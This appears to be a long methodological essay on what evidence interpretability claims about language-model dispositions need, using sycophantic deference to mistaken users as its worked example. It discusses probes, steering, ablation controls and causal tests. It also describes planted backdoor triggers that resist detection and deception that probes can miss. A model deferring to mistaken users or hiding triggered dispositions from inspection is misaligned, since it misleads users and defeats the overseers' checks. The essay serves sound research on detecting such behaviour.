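*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* offers a general explanation for these successes and failures. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal claims, in which evidence for a weaker kind of claim doesn't establish a stronger one. For example, if changing an internal state changes how often a model refuses, this shows that the intervention works for the tested prompts and conditions, but not what will happen with a new jailbreak. A claim about what a different state would have done on one prompt is stronger still, but it doesn't extend to other prompts without a model of how the parts of the network affect one another.

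The paper argues that a finding carries over to other inputs only if the experiments were varied enough to rule out explanations that would fail on those inputs. If every mistaken user in a set of prompts writes casually, the direction found from those prompts may depend on the casual tone, as it did in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*.

One pragmatic reply is to judge a method by its results on practical test tasks, without settling what it has found. The paper answers that good results on a test task predict good results elsewhere only if anything that solves the test task must also succeed elsewhere. That seems right, but researchers still have to work out which conditions to vary, and they can't vary one they haven't thought of. The paper calls the strongest kind of guarantee exceptionally difficult to obtain.

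In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supported. Some extended a result from one set of inputs to others. The count depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" as strong causal claims, so it reflects the field's wording more than the number of wrong findings.

### Claims of absence

Developers would most like to know that a model has no harmful disposition at all. An unsuccessful search supports that conclusion only as far as the search would have succeeded if there had been something to find. Suppose there is a 10% chance beforehand that a model has a hidden disposition, and a search that never raises false alarms would find it 60% of the time. If the search finds nothing:

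P(present, given nothing found) = (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4%

If the search would have found the disposition only 5% of the time, the probability barely moves, from 10% to 9.5%.

When nobody knows what triggers a behaviour, studying the model on other inputs probably won't reveal the mechanism behind it. Activation patching needs a prompt that sets off the behaviour, an attribution graph shows only active features by default, and a probe reads states that the trigger hasn't affected. The mechanism is still in the weights, so a search of the weights could in principle find it without the trigger. But Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain simple kinds of network can plant a trigger that nobody can find efficiently, even with full access to the weights. The proof doesn't cover ordinary language models or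 dispositions that arise by accident.

A search can also fail when the trigger is known. Since probes trained on ordinary falsehoods missed sycophantic lies, a researcher might have concluded that the model has no common representation of the two. Ying and colleagues show that this would have been a mistake. When they trained one probe on all their kinds of data together, it did well on every kind. A common direction existed, and the narrower training sets had failed to find it. (It may not produce the behaviour, though. Directions specific to one kind of truth steered the model better than the general one, and *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that detecting deception and controlling it can come apart.)

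Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, adopt the philosopher Deborah Mayo's standard that a test of a hypothesis is severe if the hypothesis would almost certainly fail it were the hypothesis false. We can severely test the hypothesis that a model doesn't defer to mistaken users about capital cities, because we can simulate such users in large numbers and in many styles. To severely test the hypothesis that the model has no dangerous disposition, we would need to know roughly what would trigger one. Friedman and Duede add that even a severe test shows the absence of a disposition only in the contexts the test covers.

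### How much can behaviour settle?

Friedman and Duede object more broadly to research that finds an internal state, checks it against a list of what beliefs or desires do, and concludes that the model has a belief or a desire. They think this approach is too fragile unless researchers also study behaviour across many contexts.

Their best example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Both states guide action and fit with the person's other commitments, so a probe trained on sentences labelled true and false would probably fail to distinguish them. We have to tell them apart by watching what happens as circumstances change, because acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief responds to evidence. A model that agrees that Sydney is Australia's capital may only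 be accepting the claim to keep the conversation going. One could raise the stakes by having the user book flights to the capital for a meeting with the government, and see whether the model corrects them.

Friedman and Duede also describe a case from neuroscience. To study how weakly electric fish avoid jamming each other's signals, researchers applied electric fields to the whole fish. Researchers then watched the fish hunt and learned that such broad signals were mainly for communication, while signals from prey were narrow. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. Similarly, prompts that nobody would write in practice may engage the wrong part of a model. Friedman and Duede recommend varying the prompts, the tools available, the preceding conversation, and the model's training and standing instructions.

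This is good advice, and Shapira and colleagues' study shows what it can achieve, since they varied the source and the audience before changing any weights. But behavioural evidence, like internal evidence, may not carry over from tested conditions to untested ones. Friedman and Duede accept this and regard the resulting caution as an advantage. Their argument gives us a reason to add behavioural tests to internal ones, but less reason to expect behavioural tests to better predict what a model will do in untested conditions.

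In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), Schwitzgebel argues that to believe something just is to be disposed to act, think and feel as a believer would, whatever the underlying architecture. In his blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he imagines space aliens whose internal workings are unknown to us. On his view, an alien believes there is beer in the fridge if it says so, goes there when it wants a beer, and is surprised to find none.

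Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum object that Schwitzgebel's dispositional account of belief leaves the causes of behaviour unexplained, whereas a stored representation would explain them. Schwitzgebel replies that extraverts' brains surely contain something that explains their behaviour, but nobody would define extraversion as having an internal switch set to "E". He is happy for scientists to look for such structures as long as they don't define belief by them.

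His view is hard to dispute for a tendency such as sycophancy, as opposed to a belief. Whether a model is sycophantic depends on whether it would reliably defer to mistaken users, not on whether anyone can find a feature labelled "sycophancy" inside it. But most of that pattern of behaviour consists of what the model would do in situations that haven't arisen. Internal evidence can help predict this, though it can't overrule the pattern once we know it.

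Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give internal evidence a larger role. They argue that language models have robust internal representations of the world, but leave open whether the models have robust dispositions to act. Software agents that plan and carry out long programming tasks suggest that models do have such dispositions. But users set these agents' goals, the agents often start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and small changes in a prompt can change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious objection. If having a belief requires an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour, complete access to a model's internals should eventually help to settle what it believes, although an unstable state might still not qualify as a belief.

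They offer two replies to the objection. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own goals, in which case a mechanism found in one conversation may not predict behaviour in the next. Alternatively, the varied behaviour may come from one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. Examining the model's internals could help decide between these replies, because if the second is right, the same mechanism should operate across conversations that look quite different. Shapira and colleagues found that deference to users and updating on other sources rely on shared weights. But their models deferred about as much when the user would never see the answer, which suggests that the stable element is a habit of trusting the prompt rather than a wish to please.

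## What evidence should a claim about a disposition need?

Someone who reports finding "the sycophancy direction" may mean only that it distinguishes a model's deferential replies from its other replies. They may also mean that the direction is why the model defers, even to users unlike any in the experiment. The second claim needs far more evidence than the first, and there are others in between. In rough order of strength:

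| Claim | Evidence it needs | What might be true instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A probe can decode the property | Accuracy on new inputs with different wording | The probe detects something that usually accompanies the property |
| 2. Changing the property changes the behaviour | A larger effect than control edits of similar size | Many edits of that kind would do the same |
| 3. The property carries the trigger's effect on natural inputs | Values copied from ordinary runs reproduce the effect | The edit works through a route the model doesn't normally use |
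| 4. The property accounts for most of the behaviour | Removing it removes more than half of the difference the trigger makes | Other routes do most of the work |
| 5. It does so under new triggers | The same result on kinds of input that nobody used to find it | The new inputs engage a different mechanism |

Much of the disagreement about steering comes from treating evidence for the second claim as evidence for the third or fourth.

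### Decoding

A probe can detect a property that the model doesn't use. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) reports that Sudheendra and Srivastava could detect almost perfectly from a model's internal states whether an argument was logically valid, even where the model's answers were close to chance. Changing those states along the probe's direction had weak effects, which were no more specific than the effects of changing them along random directions.

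In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a truth probe affect a model's answers. They split an existing probe into sparse autoencoder features and told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions falsely. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating features that ranked high on both changed up to 27% of the answers. Ablating the same number of features that ranked high only on similarity to the probe changed about 6%, and ablating random sets changed 1%.

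The contrast was weaker when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, where the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%. Some difference was also likely because they had chosen the shared features partly for the model's sensitivity to them. So the probe's other features do have some effect, but their place in the probe is weak evidence of how much the model relies on them. Ablating the shared features also didn't make the model honest. Of 90 changed answers in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False", regardless of whether the statement was true.

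*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Probes could decode many properties of the puzzles, but ablating those properties did about as much damage as ablating random directions, and much less than changing the whole state.

A vector can also steer a model even when a tool fails to decode it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* describes vectors that steered models with over 90% accuracy, although a standard tool for translating internal states into words produced only gibberish from them. A trained probe might have done better, so this doesn't show that a model can use information that nobody could decode. But a failure to decode with one tool shouldn't stop researchers from testing the stronger claims.

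Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Three concern a probe's readings. The readings should be mostly right where we expect the model to know the answer (accuracy) and consistent across rephrasings, negations and combinations of sentences (coherence), and the same method of reading should work on every subject (uniformity). The fourth is that the model uses the state, as one would use a belief, to decide what to write (use).

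"Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" re-examined probes that other researchers had trained for accuracy on sentences without negations. Accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test included sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", even after some training on other negated sentences. Choosing probes for coherence alone is no better, because a probe that tracks whether most Westerners believe a sentence would be about as coherent as one that tracks whether the sentence is true.

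With some changes, the conditions also suit a probe for the user's opinion. Accuracy means being right about the user's opinion rather than about Australia's capital. The probe should give the same reading for "I think it's Sydney" and "It has to be Sydney, doesn't it?", and the opposite reading for "I doubt it's Sydney". The use condition is easier to test here than for beliefs. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a true belief helps an honest model and a deceptive one do quite different things, so it is hard to predict how changing the belief should affect behaviour. A claim about a disposition, by contrast, already specifies the behaviour that should change.

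### Controls for the method itself

Many steering studies compare their direction with random ones. Eftekharizadeh argues for a stricter control, using an experiment that closely resembles the Sydney case. Each prompt was a multiple-choice question with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. The added sentence made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations mentioned the expert in at most 6.4% of cases. The experiment tested whether the computation behind the explanations still used the expert's supposed conclusion.

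To find out, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that predicted which option the expert had named, erased them from the model's state, and measured the change in the first word of the explanation. There were two controls. One was a random direction with the same statistical shape as the model's states. The other came from the same fitting procedure, after scrambling the labels that said which option the expert had named. The test is how much of the effect a control can reproduce:

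R = |effect of the control| / |effect of the direction|

The test requires the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for R to be below 0.5. In Llama-3.2-3B, the direction accounted for 95% of the variance it was fitted to predict, and its effect was clearly larger than the random direction's. A researcher who had used only the random direction as a control would have reported a success. But the scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect seems to have come from the fitting procedure.

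The effect in question was tiny, about 0.28% of what changing the expert's opinion in the prompt would do. Eftekharizadeh had also chosen the layer where the expert's option was easiest to decode, which turned out to be the second or third, probably because the option's letter stands in the prompt and early layers have hardly transformed it yet. That may be a poor place to look for a mechanism. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the controls than about the models. (Scrambling the labels also changed which pairs of options appeared together, so even this control wasn't perfectly matched.)

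Erasing a direction removes as much of it as the state contains, and that amount can differ greatly between two directions of the same length. A fourth model passed the test on one measure, but in that case the edit along the real direction was about three times as large as the edit along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as the edit along the random one. The larger edit could explain the larger effect. Eftekharizadeh still counted the result as a pass because the rule was fixed in advance, and reported the difference in edit size with it.

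A direction that fails counts as "not established", since the model might use the same information in another layer or in another form. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) adds a third verdict, "uninterpretable". The researchers steered a model's intermediate answers, but the set-up failed a check they had specified beforehand, so they drew no conclusion either way. This rule is sensible because a broken experiment can produce the same number as a real absence of effect.

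### Values from ordinary runs

The third claim concerns what the model does without steering. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, test it with pairs of prompts, one that triggers the behaviour and one that doesn't. They divide every effect by the natural difference in behaviour between the two:

installation = (behaviour after copying the feature's value from the trigger prompt into the other prompt − behaviour on the other prompt) / natural difference

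removal = (behaviour on the trigger prompt − behaviour after copying in the value from the other prompt) / natural difference

In a third test, called rescue, researchers make a change earlier in the network that alters both the feature and the behaviour. They then restore only the feature and measure how much of the behaviour comes back. In all three tests, a score of 1 means a complete effect and 0 means none.

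Che and Li mainly studied a pair of features in Gemma 2 2B that other researchers had linked to declining questions about unfamiliar people and things, similar to those Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Steering with the "unknown" feature at its published strength raised the share of declined questions from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the feature near the top of the range it reaches on ordinary prompts, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

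| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural subject (147 features, Pythia-70M) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| "Unknown" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| "Known" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

The first row shows that a representation can do well on these tests. The features in the last two rows account for little of the effect, although the information is clearly somewhere in Gemma's state. The model answered more accurately when a question used a thing's common name instead of an obscure one ("Battlefield Play4Free" against "BFP4F"). Copying the whole state from one version to the other recovered nearly all of the 11-point gain, while copying the "known" feature recovered none. These are single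 features in one small model, so the result doesn't refute the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, where researchers changed whole groups of features. But those changes were also large compared with normal activations, and nobody has reported the same test on Haiku.

The Llama direction can make the model decline, but removing it has little effect. We would expect this if the model had another route to the same behaviour, or if later layers compensated. Gemma shows the reverse, which suggests that the direction is needed but works only together with something else. Che and Li measure how strongly a model uses a feature by taking the larger of the removal and rescue effects, because backup components can hide the effect of a removal. That seems generous for Gemma, where the two figures are 0.61 and 0.09. A developer who wants to eliminate a disposition should look at the removal effect itself.

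The result also depends on how a researcher writes the value into the model. For the grammatical features, a method that matched the requested values more exactly lowered installation from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers read the residual stream, not the autoencoder's representation of it, and the two methods change the stream differently. A report of a successful installation therefore needs to specify the method, layer and tokens.

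The evidence on sycophancy supports the second claim and part of the third. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) found a direction that changes how sycophantic a model is but captures only part of the natural difference between its sycophantic and ordinary states. It also traced small circuits that transmit the effect of steering, but notes that the unmodified model may not use them. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes two earlier studies. One traced the influence of a user's opinion only to a band of layers, and the other decoded and reduced sycophantic reversals but did not establish the full mechanism.

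### Parts of a mechanism

Philosophers of neuroscience have a general test called mutual manipulability, which Carl Craver proposed in 2007. A part belongs to the mechanism of a phenomenon if changing the part changes the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon changes the part. In the Sydney case, a researcher would ablate a direction and see whether the model stops agreeing, then give an opinion to get the model to agree and see whether its state moves along that direction. Most steering studies test only whether changing the direction changes the behavior.

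Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that the second half of Craver's test is impossible under James Woodward's theory of causation, which Craver relied on. To test whether one thing affects another, Woodward requires an intervention on the first that doesn't also directly change the second. But a phenomenon is made up of the activities of its parts, so any intervention on the phenomenon also directly changes some of the parts. Such an intervention is "fat-handed", like a finger that presses two keys at once. They conclude that the test implies either that nothing is part of a mechanism or that being a part is a kind of causing, and they propose a revised theory.

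*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* replies that scientists perform such experiments all the time, so something must be wrong with the objection. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, concede more to the objection. They keep the paired experiments as a way of gathering evidence, but say that causal betweenness makes something part of a mechanism. Roughly, a part is something that lies on a causal path from the mechanism's input to its output.

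That version suits neural networks well. A researcher can run two ordinary causal experiments, changing the prompt and measuring the direction, then changing the direction and measuring the answer, without having to change "the agreement" as a whole. But both experiments can succeed for a direction that isn't on the path from prompt to answer. In the three-neuron network of Makelov and colleagues, only neuron three carries the input to the output. The equal mix of neurons one and two still passes both halves of Craver's test, because it changes with the input and patching it changes the output.

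The mix would also pass all of Che and Li's tests. Take x = 5 as the trigger and x = 1 as the other input. Installing the mix's value from the first run gives an output of 5, as in the original example. Removal subtracts (2, 2, 0) from the state (5, 0, 5), leaving (3, −2, 5) and an output of 2 × (−2) + 5 = 1. If an earlier edit turns the input from 5 into 1, restoring the mix brings the output back to 5. All three scores are therefore 1. Che and Li note that this problem should be rarer in the residual stream, which is where they edit, but that natural values of a feature can still produce an unnatural overall state. It therefore makes sense to add Tanyel and Ayvaz's whole-state check for the third claim. The mix fails that check because patching neurons one and two in full has no effect.

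Some claims describe a sequence of steps instead of a single direction. For these, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. Explanatory faithfulness is the right standard for these claims, but researchers still have to define what counts as a match, because Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough mapping can match almost any steps to a model's activations.

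### Disclosing the assumptions

None of these tests works without assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to write them down, as economists are expected to. A paper should:

- say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
- name the strategy that supports the claim;
- list the identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for the results to support that claim over its rivals;
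- test at least one of them;
- explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

Validating a proposed mechanism is not enough to identify it as the one the model uses. For example, concluding that a circuit is the mechanism because it has a high faithfulness score assumes that no other circuit would score as well.

They support the proposal with two audits. In the first, one person examined 10 papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five offered a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating the two questions, and three more did so with caveats. In the second, two people classified 30 papers. None of these had a dedicated section either, and 19 or 26 used a score in the same way, depending on how disagreements were settled.

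The numbers are less reliable than they look. Lin and Liu picked the 10 papers deliberately and say the sample can't represent the field. The coders in the larger audit worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't rule out a section on assumptions elsewhere in a paper. They also agreed only modestly about how much each paper disclosed, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At least one judgement in the first audit seems unfair. The audit lists no test that could have falsified the claims in Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small, but that study included a completeness test and reported that the circuit did badly on it.

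The case for disclosure doesn't depend on the counts, as Lin and Liu say. A bigger worry is that disclosure requires so little of researchers, who could list four assumptions, test the easiest and publish the same claim as before. Lin and Liu admit that disclosure sections might become boilerplate. The checklist from Kadu and colleagues is stricter because it names experiments, and Eftekharizadeh's rule is stricter still because researchers must withhold the claim when a control fails. But a control only guards against the alternative it was built for, so it helps to list the others too.

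### The Sydney case in numbers

Suppose a researcher tests a model on many questions about capital cities (the numbers here are invented). When the user states a wrong answer as their opinion, the model endorses it 60% of the time. When the user asks about the same answer without giving an opinion, the model endorses it 10% of the time. The mechanism has to explain this difference of 50 percentage points.

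| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe for whether the user holds the wrong opinion | 95% accuracy |
| Ablate the proposed direction | Agreement falls from 60% to 25% |
| Ablate a random direction | Agreement falls from 60% to 58% |
| Copy the direction's value from an opinion prompt into a no-opinion prompt | Agreement rises by 35 points |
| Copy the whole state at the same place | Agreement rises by 40 points |
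| Ablate the direction in a new domain, where the two rates are again 60% and 10% | Agreement falls from 60% to 50% |

The first claim holds if the test prompts were varied enough. A probe that only detects the words "I think" could also reach 95% on prompts where users always phrase their opinions that way. The earlier sentence about a brother who says it's Sydney would help as a test prompt, because it mentions an opinion that the user rejects.

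The second does too, as far as it has been tested. Ablating the direction removed 35 points, and ablating a random direction removed 2, about 6% as much. By Eftekharizadeh's standard, the researcher should also fit a direction after shuffling which prompts count as containing an opinion. Ablating that direction would have to remove fewer than 17.5 points, by a margin that allows for chance, and the two edits should be about equally large. Ablating the original direction in the prompts without an opinion would also be useful. If agreement there fell from 10% to 2%, some of the 35 points would probably come from a general reluctance to say "yes".

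For the third claim, installation is 35/50 = 0.7. The direction has 35/40 = 0.875 of the effect of the whole state. This is below 1, so there is no sign that the direction does more than the state it belongs to. The claim survives, assuming the patch didn't open a dormant pathway. If it did, the researcher could make only the second claim. The whole state produces only 40 of the 50 points, so some of the effect must depend on states elsewhere in the network.

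The fourth claim holds for capital cities if the sample is large enough, because the ablation removed 35 of the 50 points, or 70%. With 200 conversations in each condition, the 95% margin of error on the 35 points is roughly 9 points, so the true share could be from about 52% to 88% (taking the 50 points as exact). With 50 conversations, the margin is about 18 points and the share could be as low as 34%, so "most" would be unjustified. The ablated model still agrees 25% of the time, 15 points above the rate without an opinion. A second route or self-repair could account for this, so the researcher should search the ablated model again.

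The fifth claim fails. In the new domain, say medicine, the model defers just as much, but the ablation removes only 10 of the 50 points, or 20%. A developer who deleted the direction and tested the model only on capital cities would see a large improvement, but the model would still agree with half of the mistaken users who asked about medicine. If the two domains were equally common, the ablation would remove an average of 22.5 of the 50 points, or 45%. So the fourth claim holds for questions about capitals but not for mistaken users in general.

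The researcher can say that when users are wrong about capital cities, this direction carries about 70% of the effect of their opinion on the model's answer. It would be wrong to say "We found the mechanism of sycophancy", but the failure in medicine doesn't show that the model has two separate dispositions. Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity largely because a state we can read the same way everywhere is more useful to us. A disposition can have different causal bases in different domains and be just as real. The model might also use the same weights in both domains but represent the opinion along a different direction in each. To find out, the researcher could fit a new direction on the medical questions, repeat the tests there, and check whether ablating one set of weights reduces deference in both domains.
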